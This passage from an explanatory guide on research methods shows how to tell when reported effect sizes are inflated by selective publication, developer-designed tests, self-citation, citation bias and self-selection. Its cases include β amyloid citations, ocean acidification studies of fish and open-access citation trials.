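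Sample size and selection also interact, because a journal that prefers significant results will collect exaggerated estimates from small trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by low power, explains about 70% of the difference between the academic and nudge-unit trials, or about 5.1 of the 7.3 points. The effect of sample size is harder to explain in education research. Neitzel and colleagues found that publication bias, stronger programmes and differences in rigour did not fully explain it even in combination, according to their abstract in the Best Evidence Encyclopedia.

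Perhaps the larger effects are real because developers evaluate better products. Wolf and colleagues addressed this by comparing studies of the same programme, but a developer may still train the teachers more thoroughly or choose keener schools. The benefit would then be real, but a school that bought the programme without that support wouldn't get it. For nudges, differences between interventions account for most of the remaining 30% of the gap. Academics and government units tested different kinds of nudge on different subjects, so part of the 8.7 points reflects what the academics chose to try. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) concerns two further possibilities: how motivated people were before the nudge, and whether the nudged action merely replaces something else they would have done.

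The choice of outcome measure is harder to separate from the developer's influence, because developers influence results partly through that choice. Cheung and Slavin found effects about twice as large on tests made by the experimenters as on independent tests. Slavin and Madden had earlier found much larger effects, in every comparison, on tests of material taught only to pupils in the programme. A larger review of 373 studies and 1,553 effect sizes from the What Works Clearinghouse, summarised by EdCentral, also found larger effects on tests made by researchers or developers than on independent ones.

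The evidence for Project CRISS, a reading programme, had several of these problems. Straight Talk on Evidence describes an unpublished trial that found an improvement of 1.1 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 86th percentile. The trial had 231 pupils in only 12 classrooms, and the research team had designed the reading test. A later, larger trial had disappointing results. The first figure might have been accurate for that test in those classrooms, but it was a poor guide to what other schools could expect.

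A complete record can therefore still mislead. If a company published every trial it ever ran, but ran them all on a test built around its own product, every figure would overstate the effect to expect on anyone else's test. Registering the trials in advance would not help, because the company would have chosen the flattering measure before it saw any data.

Ordinary quality checks don't remove the difference either. Lundh and colleagues found that industry-sponsored studies were no worse than others on most standard items for risk of bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, and were better on blinding (keeping patients or staff unaware of who receives the drug). But the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often (risk ratio 0.83, 0.70 to 0.98). Comparing a report's summary with its tables is therefore useful even when the methods look sound.

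### Questions to put to an internal report

A reader should first find out how many tests the organisation ran. In the earlier example, a company ran 200 tests on each version of a product and saw failures fall from 10% to 5%. Suppose that the revision actually did nothing and both versions fail 10% of the time. The standard error of the difference is then 3.0 percentage points. If the company repeats the whole comparison and reports only the best result, luck alone produces an improvement:

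| Comparisons run | Average best result | Chance of at least one significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 2.5% |
| 6 | 3.8 points | 14% |
| 20 | 5.6 points | 40% |

If a company ran 20 independent comparisons of a useless revision, the best result would on average be slightly larger than the five-point gain in the example. Twenty analyses of the same data would overlap, so the inflation would be smaller, but it would not disappear.

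The number of tests matters less if the company reports them all, so the reader should find out who chose the ones in the report, and when. A plan dated before the first result is good evidence that the choice didn't depend on the results. If the report presents "key results" or "selected findings", someone chose them, usually without saying how. The reader should also look for exclusions within each test. The reading specialist Timothy Shanahan described a study that dropped struggling pupils from the programme group if they didn't finish but kept similar pupils in the comparison group. That raises the programme group's average even if the programme teaches nothing.

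It also matters who defined the outcome and who gained from the result. The gain need not be financial, since a government team may want its budget renewed and an academic may want a publication. The direction of any bias depends on what the interested party wants. A manufacturer wants a high figure for benefits and a low one for side effects, so freedom to select results would lead it to overstate benefits and understate side effects.

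Finally, could an unfavourable result have appeared in this document? It probably could if the organisation has published failures before, in the same series of reports and with the same prominence. If an outsider holds a list of the tests, the reader can check the report against it. Few industries have an equivalent of the FDA's files. AI developers, for instance, still largely decide what their system cards include.

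| What the reader learns | Expected direction of bias |
|---|---|
| An outsider knew of every test in advance and all the results are available | Little from selection; the figure may well be smaller than published ones |
| The organisation chose which results to report and gains from a high figure | Too high |
| The organisation chose which results to report and gains from a low figure | Too low |
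| All results are available, but the organisation built the outcome measure around its product | Too high as a guide to other measures |
| The number of tests is unknown, or the organisation's interests conflict | Unknown |

Animal studies of statins, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs, found larger effects when industry did not sponsor them, according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. Industry-sponsored studies were also, if anything, less likely to report favourable results (risk ratio 0.74, 0.44 to 1.23). One plausible reason is that a company deciding whether to pay for human trials loses money if its animal results are too optimistic, while an academic laboratory may find a positive result easier to publish. The same company could have the opposite incentive once it has a drug to sell. A report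 written to guide an investment therefore deserves different treatment from one written for customers, even if both come from the same department.

The evidence on harms is also too limited to support a rule. Lundh and colleagues found only four papers that compared how often sponsored and other studies reported favourable results on harms, and the interval around their estimate ran from 0.64 to 2.93. This comparison neither confirms nor rules out the reasonable suspicion that companies understate side effects.

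A reader who knows that results are missing, but not what they were, can count them as zero to see how much they could matter. DellaVigna and Linos did this for their one missing result, and it also works when more are missing. The two published vilazodone trials had 877 patients and gave an effect of 0.28. Four unpublished trials had 1,037 patients at the doses that Turner and colleagues included. Setting those four to zero and weighting by patients gives 0.28 × 877 / 1,914, or 0.13. The FDA files show that the actual figure was 0.16, so the estimate was slightly low but much closer than the published 0.28. The actual figure could also be well below such an estimate, because a missing trial may have found that the product did harm.

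## Trace a self-cited figure to its independent evidence

An internal report makes it obvious who measured the effect. A figure in a journal article may look much better supported because it has a dozen references, even if they all lead back to the same laboratory. The reader needs to know how many separate groups have measured the effect, which the number of references doesn't show.

Most self-citation is an ordinary result of working on one problem for years. A team that described its method in one paper has to cite that paper in the next, and a laboratory may have only its own results to cite if no other has the right equipment or patients. Self-citation misleads when a team cites several of its own papers as though each were a separate confirmation. "Six studies found an effect of about 0.5" could mean that six teams each ran a study, or that one team reported on the same 60 patients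 six times.

The share of self-citations in a reference list doesn't show whether an effect is accurate or independently supported. A paper full of self-citations may still report an accurate effect. A paper can also rely entirely on one laboratory without any self-citations if its authors work elsewhere. Removing self-citations from a citation count doesn't help either, because the count measures attention rather than evidence.

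### A claim repeated in 242 papers

Many researchers believe that β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, searched the medical index PubMed for every English-language paper that made a statement about this claim. He found 242 papers with 675 citations between them, and mapped them as a claim-specific citation network, in which each point is a paper and each line is a citation about the claim. Unlike an ordinary citation count, this network excludes citations for methods and unrelated findings.

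Only ten of the papers had original data that bore directly on the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of these probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. Three of those six, from independent laboratories, covered 35 patients in total. Twenty-eight of the patients had no affected muscle fibres and the other seven had five or fewer each, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to original data.

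Greenberg calls this citation bias, the systematic neglect of papers that conflict with a claim. Loyalty to a famous laboratory does not fully explain it, because that laboratory also produced two of the six neglected papers. Its members left one of the two uncited while making 104 citations to other original data on β amyloid. Checking for a high self-citation rate would not have revealed that they had omitted their own paper.

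The second distortion was amplification, in which authors support a claim by citing papers that have no data on it, such as reviews and animal studies. Greenberg counted citation paths, chains in which one paper cites a second, the second cites a third, and so on. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 21 citations and 28 paths. About 95% of all paths ran through four reviews, all by one research group and none with new patient data.

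He calls the third distortion invention, because the claim changed as authors passed it on. Some papers had suggested as a hypothesis that β amyloid accumulates before other abnormalities appear, and later authors cited them as if they had stated it as fact. Nine of the 37 citations offered as support for this idea led to papers that did not mention the timing. Other authors cited abstracts as if they were full papers. Three papers cited a study as confirmation of the main claim, although it had found no β amyloid in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two.

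Greenberg found the same habits in grant proposals. He requested 27 from the US National Institutes of Health and received nine, eight of which contained citation bias or invention. The nine were not a random sample, and classifying statements as supportive or critical takes judgement. A colleague checked 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

Greenberg studied why people believed the claim, and he did no experiments to test it. But he did examine the four supportive papers and found that they gave no figures for how many muscle fibres were affected. Someone who followed the citations back to those papers would not have found an effect size.

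### Bisphenol A and swimming pools

Later researchers measured how strongly self-citation and positive conclusions predict which papers authors cite. Duyx, Urlings and colleagues (2017), in *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water and childhood asthma*, mapped citations among 36 articles on whether indoor pools cause asthma in children. Urlings, Duyx and colleagues (2019), in *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A*, did the same for 169 publications on a chemical used in plastics. For every pair of papers in which the older was available when the newer was submitted, both teams recorded whether the newer paper cited the older.

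| | Swimming and asthma | Bisphenol A |
|---|---|---|
| Citations made, out of those possible | 191 of 570 (34%) | 808 of 12,432 (6.5%) |
| Odds ratio for citing a paper with a shared author | 5.2 (3.1 to 8.8) | 5.2 (3.8 to 7.0) |
| Odds ratio for citing a paper that concluded there was harm | 1.8 (1.1 to 2.9) | 1.7 (1.3 to 2.0) |

In the swimming network, authors made 64% of the possible citations to their own papers and 28% of the possible citations to other people's. That is 2.3 times the rate, so the odds ratio of 5.2 does not mean they cited themselves five times as often. In both networks, citation was linked less strongly to positive conclusions than to self-citation. In the swimming network, the odds ratio for positive papers fell to 1.4, with an interval from 0.8 to 2.3, when Duyx and colleagues classified papers by their data rather than their stated conclusions.

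Two rival groups dominated the swimming literature. One had written 12 articles, 11 of which concluded that chlorinated pools were linked to asthma, and the other had written nine, none of which did. Both groups favoured their own work in their citations. If heavy self-citation signalled an inflated effect, it would count equally against the group that found little or no effect. Urlings and colleagues also caution that self-citation need not bias a field, since authors cite their earlier papers to explain a method or introduce a topic. They did not record where in each paper the self-citations appeared, so they couldn't tell how many served as evidence.

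The same five researchers built both networks with much the same method, so the near-identical odds ratios for self-citation are not an independent replication. The second network still adds evidence because it covers different papers, but it adds less than a network built by an unconnected team would.

### Ocean acidification and fish behaviour

Seawater becomes more acidic as it absorbs carbon dioxide. In 2009 and 2010, three papers in prestigious, peer-reviewed journals reported that this acidification would drastically change how fish behave, for example by leaving them unable to recognise a predator's smell. The papers drew wide news coverage and millions of dollars in research funding.

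For *Meta-analysis reveals an extreme “decline effect” in the impacts of ocean acidification*, Clements, Sundin and colleagues (2022) collected 91 peer-reviewed studies of how acidification affects fish behaviour. They measured each effect as a log response ratio and ignored its sign, because it is often unclear whether a change in behaviour helps or harms a fish. The average magnitude fell from above 5 in 2009–2010 to below 0.5 after 2015. A value of 5 means that one group's average was about 148 times the other's, and 0.5 means 1.65 times.

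The decline remained when the researchers analysed only warm-water species, only behaviour that depends on smell, or only larvae, so a shift towards hardier fish or other kinds of behaviour did not explain it. Sample size explained some of the decline. Of the 15 studies with an average magnitude above 1, 13 used fewer than 30 fish per treatment.

The journal's editors then asked whether the original investigators accounted for the trend. Clements and colleagues removed all 41 studies that involved Philip Munday or Danielle Dixson, the lead investigators of the early papers, and found no decline from 2012 to 2019 in the remaining 50. Reviewers of the first papers could not have run this analysis, because every study before 2012 had at least one of the two as an author. For the same reason, nobody knows what another team would have found in 2009. The analysis also can't show why results from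 studies with Munday or Dixson differed from those of other teams. False data, unusually sensitive species or a method that other teams did not use could have produced the same pattern.

In *Reanalysis shows there is not an extreme decline effect in fish ocean acidification studies*, Munday (2022) objected to how Clements and colleagues had handled zeros. The log response ratio can't be calculated if one group's average is zero, so they replaced zeros with 0.0001, even when the measurements were percentages. If no fish in the control group swim towards a predator's smell and all the fish in acidified water do, the log response ratio is 4.6 when the zero is replaced with 1%, 6.9 with 0.1%, and 13.8 with 0.0001%. Zeros were more common in the earliest experiments, so the choice inflated those effect sizes most. After replacing zeros with 0.1% and making several other corrections to the dataset,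 Munday found an average effect size just under 3 in 2009–2010, followed by a gentler decline.

The early average of "above 5" therefore depends heavily on an arithmetic convention. But an average near 3 would still mean a roughly 20-fold difference, and Munday agrees that effects have shrunk. He attributes the decline to the variety of species and behaviours that researchers have since tested, and to changes in method. Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Munday had led the early studies, and all three of Clements's co-authors, Josefin Sundin, Timothy Clark and Fredrik Jutfelt, had helped write a 2020 replication that found no impairment in coral reef fish.

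According to Yasinski's *Study Refutes Findings that Acidification Affects Fish Behavior*, that replication used standardised methods and video recordings. Munday and his colleagues replied that it had changed important details of the original experiments. One of them, Göran Nilsson, also called the evidence for an effect "overwhelming" in a James Cook University media release and pointed to more than 85 peer-reviewed papers by many authors. Clements and colleagues later collected a similar number, 91, but two people had contributed to 41 of them.

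In 2022 *Science* retracted a 2014 paper by Dixson on reef fish and chemical cues, after the University of Delaware said it no longer had confidence in the data. Yasinski reports that Dixson "categorically" denies the allegations against her. Ecology Letters also retracted one of the early acidification papers, by Dixson, Munday and Jones, more than 16 years after it first appeared online. Someone outside the team had complained that the variance in the data was statistically implausible (*RETRACTION*, 2026).

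Acidification may still affect fish. Esbaugh (2023), in *Recalibrating the significance of the decline effect in fish ocean acidification research*, converted the results published after 2010 into percentages and calculated an average impairment of 35%. That figure is probably too high, because ignoring the sign of each effect makes random error look like impairment. If the true effect were zero and each study had a standard error of 0.3, the average magnitude would still be 0.24, which the same conversion would turn into an impairment of about 21%. Esbaugh also cites better evidence from studies that measured nerve signals directly. In one, European seabass in water with more carbon dioxide had to be 42% closer to a smell to detect it. This supports an effect in particular species, but not the sweeping one that the first papers reported.

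### When the original authors repeat a study

The original team often runs the replications that should settle such disputes. *Replication*, an article on medical education, describes a survey of 164,589 papers in the 100 leading education journals. Only 221 were replications, and more than half of those shared authors with the original study. Almost two thirds of the replications confirmed the original result. The success rate was about 50% when no original author took part, which implies that it was roughly 80% when one did.

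Replications are also scarce in psychology. Makel, Plucker and Hegarty estimated in 2012 that 1.07% of articles in the field were replications, according to *Psychology, replication & beyond*. Only 18% of those repeated the original method directly. The rest changed it, which makes a failure to replicate harder to interpret because the original authors can blame the changes, as Munday's group did.

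Original authors may succeed more often at replicating their own findings because they know how to run the experiment. Protzko and Schooler (2020), in *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect*, tested a version of this explanation with 100 attempts to replicate five psychology studies. They measured each replicator's standing by the h-index, which is 20 for someone with 20 papers that have at least 20 citations each. The h-index did not predict whether a replication succeeded, but it is a poor measure of laboratory skill and does not measure familiarity with a particular procedure.

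Selective publication is another possible reason. In the survey behind *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research*, 874 researchers had tried to replicate their own published work, and 373 (43%) had failed at least once. Only 36% of the 874 had published their most recent attempt. The survey doesn't show whether failures were less likely to be published, but a team has little reason to publicize that its own finding didn't hold up. Outsiders may also choose to replicate findings they already doubt, which would lower their success rate even if they did everything correctly.

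The share of replications done by the original authors varies widely. *Epidemiological characteristics and prevalence rates of research reproducibility across disciplines* covers 177 studies from 2018 and 2019, nearly half of them in psychology. Of these, 16 (9%) shared authors with the original study. Another 44 teams had been in contact with the original authors. Such contact can help a team copy the method accurately without giving the original authors control over the result.

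Separate authors don't always make evidence independent. Psychotherapy researchers use the term researcher allegiance for an investigator's attachment to one of the treatments in a trial. Reviewers usually infer it from the investigator's history, such as whether they invented the therapy or trained others in it. Trials that compare two therapies tend to favour the one the investigators prefer. The investigators may have given that therapy better-trained therapists or a weak competitor. But they may also prefer it because it did well in earlier trials, so the association doesn't prove that allegiance biased the result. A former student of a therapy's inventor can have the same allegiance as the inventor, even when running a trial at another university that shares no authors or data with the earlier ones. A trial designed jointly by supporters of both therapies offers better protection against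 allegiance bias.

### Find the data and group the papers

To trace a figure, a reader should first list every paper the author cites for it and open each one. In *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* (2019), Letrud and Hernes examined 613 articles that cited one of three critiques of the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them. The citing authors accepted the effect in 468 of these articles and rejected it in only 40. In 404, they cited a critique as though it supported the effect. A citation to a paper with a relevant-sounding title is therefore weak evidence of what that paper found.

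If a cited paper has no data on the effect, the reader should follow its references until they lead to original measurements or run out. Reviews and animal studies may be useful for other reasons, but they don't add new measurements of the effect in people. The reader also needs to search a database for studies that nobody in the chain cited. Urlings and colleagues avoided finding papers through reference lists because that would have missed the neglected ones. Of the 169 publications they examined, 60 had no citations from the others.

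The next step is to group papers that share authors or data. If paper A shares an author with B, and B uses the same patients as C, all three belong together. When papers don't mention shared data, matching recruitment dates, hospitals, sample sizes or registry numbers may reveal it. The rule needs some judgement, since it would otherwise put two rival teams' papers in one group because one scientist briefly worked with both.

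The reader can then recalculate the average several times, leaving out a different group each time, which statisticians call a leave-one-group-out analysis. Suppose 12 equally precise papers report a standardised mean difference. Eight come from group A and average 0.50. Four other groups contributed one paper each, with effects of 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05.

| Papers included | Average effect |
|---|---|
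| All 12 | 0.37 |
| Without group A | 0.10 |
| Without group B (0.20) | 0.38 |
| Without group C (0.10) | 0.39 |
| Without group D or E (0.05 each) | 0.40 |

Dropping any one of the four small groups barely changes the effect, but dropping group A cuts it by almost three quarters, from 0.37 to 0.10. The reader should report both figures and find out what group A did differently. The true value is not necessarily 0.10, because group A may have used a stronger treatment or more suitable participants. The analysis also can't detect unpublished studies, for which researchers use funnel plots and selection models.

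### Count what the papers are worth together

Dropping a group throws away all its data, while counting its papers as independent gives them too much weight. A compromise is to calculate how many independent papers they are worth. If n equally precise papers have errors with a correlation of ρ (rho) between any two of them, the effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of n independent results, each with variance v, has variance v/n. If each pair of errors has a positive correlation ρ, the errors cancel less and the variance rises to (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ). The effective number is the number of independent results whose average would have that same variance.

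Eight papers whose estimates have a pairwise correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.6) = 8 / 5.2, or about 1.5, independent papers. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.10, treating all eight as independent gives their average a standard error of 0.035, but the correct figure is 0.081.

| Correlation between papers | Effective number of 8 papers | Maximum, however many papers |
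|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last column is 1/ρ. A correlation of 0.6 would mean that 60% of the variation in results comes from differences between groups and 40% from differences between papers by the same group. At that correlation, a group could publish a hundred more papers and still provide less information than two independent ones. The correlation is seldom known, so it makes sense to try several values.

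A multilevel model estimates these two kinds of variation from the data by treating each result as the sum of an overall average, a deviation shared by all results from one group, and a deviation specific to the paper. Duyx and colleagues used the same approach for citations, because one author's citation choices are related. In the example of 12 papers, a correlation of 0.6 would give group A the weight of about 1.5 papers, and the overall estimate would be 0.21 instead of 0.37. With a correlation of 1, each group would count once and the estimate would be 0.18.

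Cluster-robust standard errors correct the estimate's uncertainty without changing the estimate. The calculation adds up each group's deviations from the overall average before squaring them, so eight papers from one group that all lie above the average count as one large deviation rather than eight small ones. If group A's results are close together, the ordinary standard error of the 0.37 average is about 0.06, and the cluster-robust one is about 0.11. Even 0.11 may be too small, because the method works poorly with few groups, although statisticians have developed corrections.

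Both methods need results from several groups. When one group wrote all the papers, you can't estimate how much another group's result would differ, and the standard error measures only how consistently that group gets its own result. The accurate description of such an effect is "one group has reported this in eight papers".

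## Control for self-citation in citation studies

When the effect size is itself a difference in citations, as in "papers with a preprint receive 20% more citations", authors may have produced part of the 20% by citing themselves. This is a different problem from several papers resting on the same evidence. A reader needs to know which citations the study counted and how else the two groups of papers differ.

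### Types and levels of self-citation

Costas, van Leeuwen and Bordons (2010), in *Self-citations at the meso and individual levels*, distinguish author self-citations from co-author self-citations for individual researchers, and count both as self-citations of the paper. If Ana and Ben write a paper together and Ana cites it in a later paper, that is an author self-citation for her. If Ben cites it in a paper that Ana didn't help write, that is a co-author self-citation for her. An institutional self-citation comes from another paper by the same institution, and a journal self-citation comes from another article in the same journal.

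When a study's outcome is how often a paper was cited, the relevant self-citation rate is the share of citations received, which can differ from the share of citations made. If five of the 40 references in Ana's new paper are to her own work, self-citations are 12.5% of the citations she makes there. If her earlier papers have received 400 citations and 20 came from her, self-citations are 5% of the citations she has received.

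The share of self-citations varies widely. *Author Self-Citation in the General Medicine Literature* (Kulkarni, Aziz and colleagues, 2011) followed 328 articles from three leading medical journals for about eight years. Author self-citations made up 6.5% of the 82,183 citations, and journal self-citations 1.1%. Costas and colleagues studied papers by 715 scientists at the Spanish National Research Council and found that author and co-author self-citations together made up 22% of citations in biology and biomedicine and 36% in materials science.

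Self-citations also arrive early, since authors know their results before anyone else. In materials science, they made up about half of the citations in the first year after publication but only about 20% in the tenth. Self-citation can therefore distort citation counts taken after one year much more than counts taken after ten.

### Rankings with and without self-citations

The best-known test of how much self-citation matters is a database often called the list of the world's top 2% of scientists. It combines six citation measures into one score and ranks each scientist with and without self-citations. A citation counts as a self-citation if any author of the cited paper also wrote the citing paper. *A standardized citation metrics author database annotated for scientific field* (Ioannidis, Baas and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a paper by 12 authors with 102 citations. If 24 of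 those come from papers by at least one of the 12, 78 remain after self-citations are excluded. Among the 100,000 top-ranked scientists, the median share of self-citations was 12.7%, and the range was 0% to 93.8%. Ioannidis and colleagues advise against using any citation measure for scientists with very high shares, because their citations may have other problems too.

Removing self-citations changes few positions near the top. Ioannidis, Boyack and Baas (2020), in *Updated science-wide author databases of standardized citation indicators*, found that 4.9% of the scientists in the top 2% of their subfield dropped out of it, and only 15 people fell below the top 10%. Boyack himself moved from 50th to 52nd out of 10,391. These figures are from the 2020 update. The latest edition came out on 7 October 2026 and covers citations up to the end of 2025, according to EdexLive's *What is the Stanford–Elsevier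 World's Top 2% Scientists List?*

*Self-citation pattern among world's top 2 % of the scientists* (Abdalla, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of the same database, reports far larger changes, but it ranked fields by different measures before and after excluding self-citations. The first ranking used the number of citations, and the second used the percentage of citations that were not self-citations. Clinical medicine fell from first to 12th among 20 fields, and physics and astronomy fell from fourth to 20th. If you rank by number both times, clinical medicine stays first and physics and astronomy stays fourth. Clinical medicine had 96.0 million citations in 2022 with self-citations and 85.8 million without, and no other field came close to either figure. The percentages are still useful. Self-citations ranged from 4.5% of citations in economics and business to 20.9% in physics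 and astronomy.

Self-citations can matter more lower down a ranking. Costas and colleagues ranked the Spanish scientists by citations per paper. Removing self-citations did not significantly change the order in biology and biomedicine, but it did in materials science, mostly among scientists in the bottom half.

Self-citation still matters when comparing two groups of papers. Scientists' citation totals often differ by a factor of ten or more, so losing 13% of them seldom changes the scientists' ranking, but self-citation could explain all of a 20% difference between groups.

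### Excluding self-citations

The simplest control is to exclude citations where the citing and cited papers share an author. Suppose papers with preprints average 12 citations, including 3 self-citations, and other papers average 9, including 1. Excluding self-citations reduces the gap from 3 citations to 1.

| | With a preprint | Without | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All citations | 12 | 9 | 12 / 9 = 1.33, or 33% |
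| Self-citations | 3 (25%) | 1 (11%) | |
| Citations from others | 9 | 8 | 9 / 8 = 1.125, or 12.5% |

Two of the three extra citations were self-citations. The advantage shrinks when self-citations are excluded because their share differs between the groups. Excluding them multiplies the ratio by (1 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.11). If self-citations had made up 25% of the citations in both groups, excluding them would have lowered both averages but left the advantage at 33%.

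Excluding self-citations depends on recognising authors correctly. Kulkarni and colleagues checked 20 articles by hand and found that the citation database Scopus had missed 14 of 312 self-citations, but had not mislabelled any other citations as self-citations. An error of that size hardly matters unless it is more common in one of the groups being compared.

A bigger limitation is that controlling for self-citation treats former students, departmental colleagues and friendly editors as outsiders, though they may also favour a paper. *From Excessive Journal Self-Cites to Citation Stacking* (Heneberg, 2016) describes three Romanian physics journals with low to moderate rates of journal self-citation. Yet citations from within the trio made up 56% to 65% of those counted in each journal's impact factor, the average number of citations to its recent articles. Removing each journal's citations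 to itself would have left most of the citations from within the trio in the count.

Excluding self-citations also doesn't control for factors associated with self-citation, such as team size. A larger team has more members who may cite the paper later, and more colleagues and conference audiences who hear about it. In the Spanish biology papers, each additional author was associated with about 0.5 more self-citations and three more citations from other people. If preprinted papers have larger teams, most of the resulting citation advantage would remain after excluding self-citations.

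### Controls for field, time and author

Field and year normalisation divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field and year. A paper with 12 citations where the average is 16 scores 0.75, and one with 6 where the average is 4 scores 1.5. Without this step, a preprint advantage could simply mean that preprints are more common in fields where everyone cites more. Ioannidis and colleagues found that the median scientist with at least five papers had 212 citations in biomedical research but 52 in mathematics and statistics. Normalisation does not remove self-citations. If researchers remove them from the papers but not from the field average, every score will be too low, especially in fields with heavy self-citation.

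An equal citation window counts citations over the same period for every paper, such as the first three years after publication, which keeps older papers from having higher counts merely because they have had longer to collect citations. It doesn't fully solve the problem for preprints, because if a preprint appears eight months before the journal article, other researchers have had eight extra months to read it when the window opens. Starting the window at the preprint's release would remove that head start, but it would also change what the study measures, since early release is one of the main reasons to post a preprint.

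Regression can adjust for several differences at once. Citation counts are very uneven, with many papers at zero and a few in the hundreds, so researchers often use negative binomial regression, which is designed for such counts:

ln(μ) = β₀ + β₁ × preprint + β₂ × number of authors + …

variance = μ + αμ²

Here μ is the expected number of citations, and "preprint" is 1 for papers that have one and 0 for the rest. The term α allows the counts to vary more than they would if citations arrived independently at a constant rate. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of μ, having a preprint multiplies the expected count by exp(β₁), so the percentage difference is exp(β₁) − 1. With no other variables in the model, the example gives β₁ = ln(12/9) = 0.288 for all citations, a difference of 33%. For citations from others, β₁ is 0.118, a difference of 12.5%. If that coefficient had a standard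 error of 0.05, its 95% interval would run from 0.020 to 0.216, an advantage of 2% to 24%.

The regression adjusts only for the variables the researchers measured and put in the equation. Its citation counts still include self-citations unless someone removed them first.

Matching pairs each preprinted paper with a similar one that has no preprint, perhaps from the same journal and year, with the same number of authors and similarly well-known ones. The comparison is easy to understand and doesn't depend on the form of an equation. But two papers can match on every recorded characteristic even if one has a much more interesting result. Papers without a good match are also excluded, so the estimate may not apply to them.

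Author fixed effects go further by comparing papers by the same person. The regression gives each author a separate starting level, which absorbs anything about that author that stays constant, including fame and a habit of self-citation. Consider two authors with ten papers each:

| | Papers with a preprint | Their average citations | Papers without | Their average citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
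| Author A | 8 | 15 | 2 | 12 |
| Author B | 2 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Both | 10 | 13 | 10 | 5.6 |

For each of two authors, A and B, preprinted papers have 25% more citations than the author's other papers. Pooling their papers gives an advantage of 132% because the more famous author posts more preprints. Author fixed effects recover the 25%, but they can't show whether A and B posted the papers they thought were best. Authors who post everything or nothing contribute no information to the estimate, and fixed effects don't account for any changes in an author's reputation and habits during a career.

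### When subtraction corrects too little

Removing self-citations from a count does not remove the citations from other people that they may have attracted. Fowler and Aksnes tested for this effect in 2007, using more than half a million citations to articles by Norwegian scientists. After they adjusted for other differences between authors, each additional self-citation was associated with about one more citation from others after one year and about three more after five. Scientific American's *On Self-Citation* gives the increase after ten years as 3.65 and reports that the association turned negative only for authors with about 40 to 50 self-citations a year.

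The result in the preprint example depends heavily on how many outside citations each self-citation attracts to the same paper. The table subtracts those outside citations from both groups.

| Outside citations attracted by each self-citation | With a preprint | Without | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 12.5% |
| 0.25 | 8.25 | 7.75 | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | −14% |

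If every two self-citations brought in one citation from another author, self-citation would explain the whole remaining advantage. At the Norwegian five-year estimate of three per self-citation, self-citations and the citations they brought in would account for every citation to preprinted papers. That is not believable, so applying the estimate mechanically would be a mistake.

The true number may be lower, for two reasons. First, Fowler and Aksnes studied authors, so the extra citations could go to any of an author's papers, including ones the author had not cited. Second, their data are observational. A scientist whose project is going well will publish follow-up papers that cite the earlier ones, and other people will cite a successful project more anyway, so some of the three citations would have come without the self-citation. The table is most useful for seeing how strong the effect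 would have to be to overturn a result.

### When adjustment corrects too much

A preprint can also cause self-citations. Early comments on it may help the team finish a follow-up study sooner, and the follow-up will cite the first paper. A study of how a preprint changes a paper's total citations should count that self-citation. A study of how much more other researchers use the paper should exclude it, but keep any outside citations that the follow-up attracted, since the preprint caused those too.

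Leaving self-citations in the count and controlling for their number in the regression is riskier. The model then compares papers with the same number of self-citations, say three. Some papers have three because a preprint sped up the follow-up work. Papers without a preprint are more likely to have reached three because the project was unusually productive, and productive projects also attract more outside citations. Papers with preprints are therefore compared with papers from more productive projects, which makes preprints look less useful than they are.

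An author's rate of self-citation before the paper appeared is a safer control, because the preprint can't have changed it. It adjusts for the author's habit without removing any effect the preprint had on later self-citation. Ideally, studies should report the citation advantage both with and without self-citations. If the two figures are close, it matters less which one is right.

### Open access and self-selection

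Early studies found that open-access articles, which are free to read online, received far more citations than subscription articles. Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008), in *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, describe differences of 200% to 700% as routine in that literature. They suspected self-selection, meaning that authors made their best papers free or that highly cited authors chose open access more often.

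Self-selection alone can produce a sizeable citation advantage. Suppose free access has no effect on citations, and a research group has 50 strong papers that average 12 citations and 50 weaker ones that average 6. The group pays for open access for 15 of the strong papers and 5 of the weaker ones. The open-access papers average 10.5 citations and the others 8.6, an advantage of 22%. Excluding self-citations wouldn't remove this advantage, because other people also cite the strong papers more.

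*Citation Advantage of Open Access Articles* (Eysenbach, 2006) used a more careful observational design than most. It compared 212 PNAS articles whose authors had paid for open access with 1,280 others from the same journal, adjusting for the number of authors, their publication and citation records, discipline, country, funding and how they had submitted the article. Davis and colleagues report that it still found large, significant differences in citations within four to ten months of publication. But none of those adjustments accounts for an author's private opinion that one paper is better than another.

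Instead of letting authors choose open access, Davis's team randomly assigned it to 247 articles in 11 physiology journals and left 1,372 behind a subscription. In the first six months, the free articles had 89% more full-text downloads and 42% more PDF downloads. But after 9 to 12 months, 59% of them had at least one citation, compared with 63% of the subscription articles. Using negative binomial regression, the team estimated that the free articles received 5% fewer citations, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% fewer to 10% more (rate ratio 0.95, 0.81 to 1.10).

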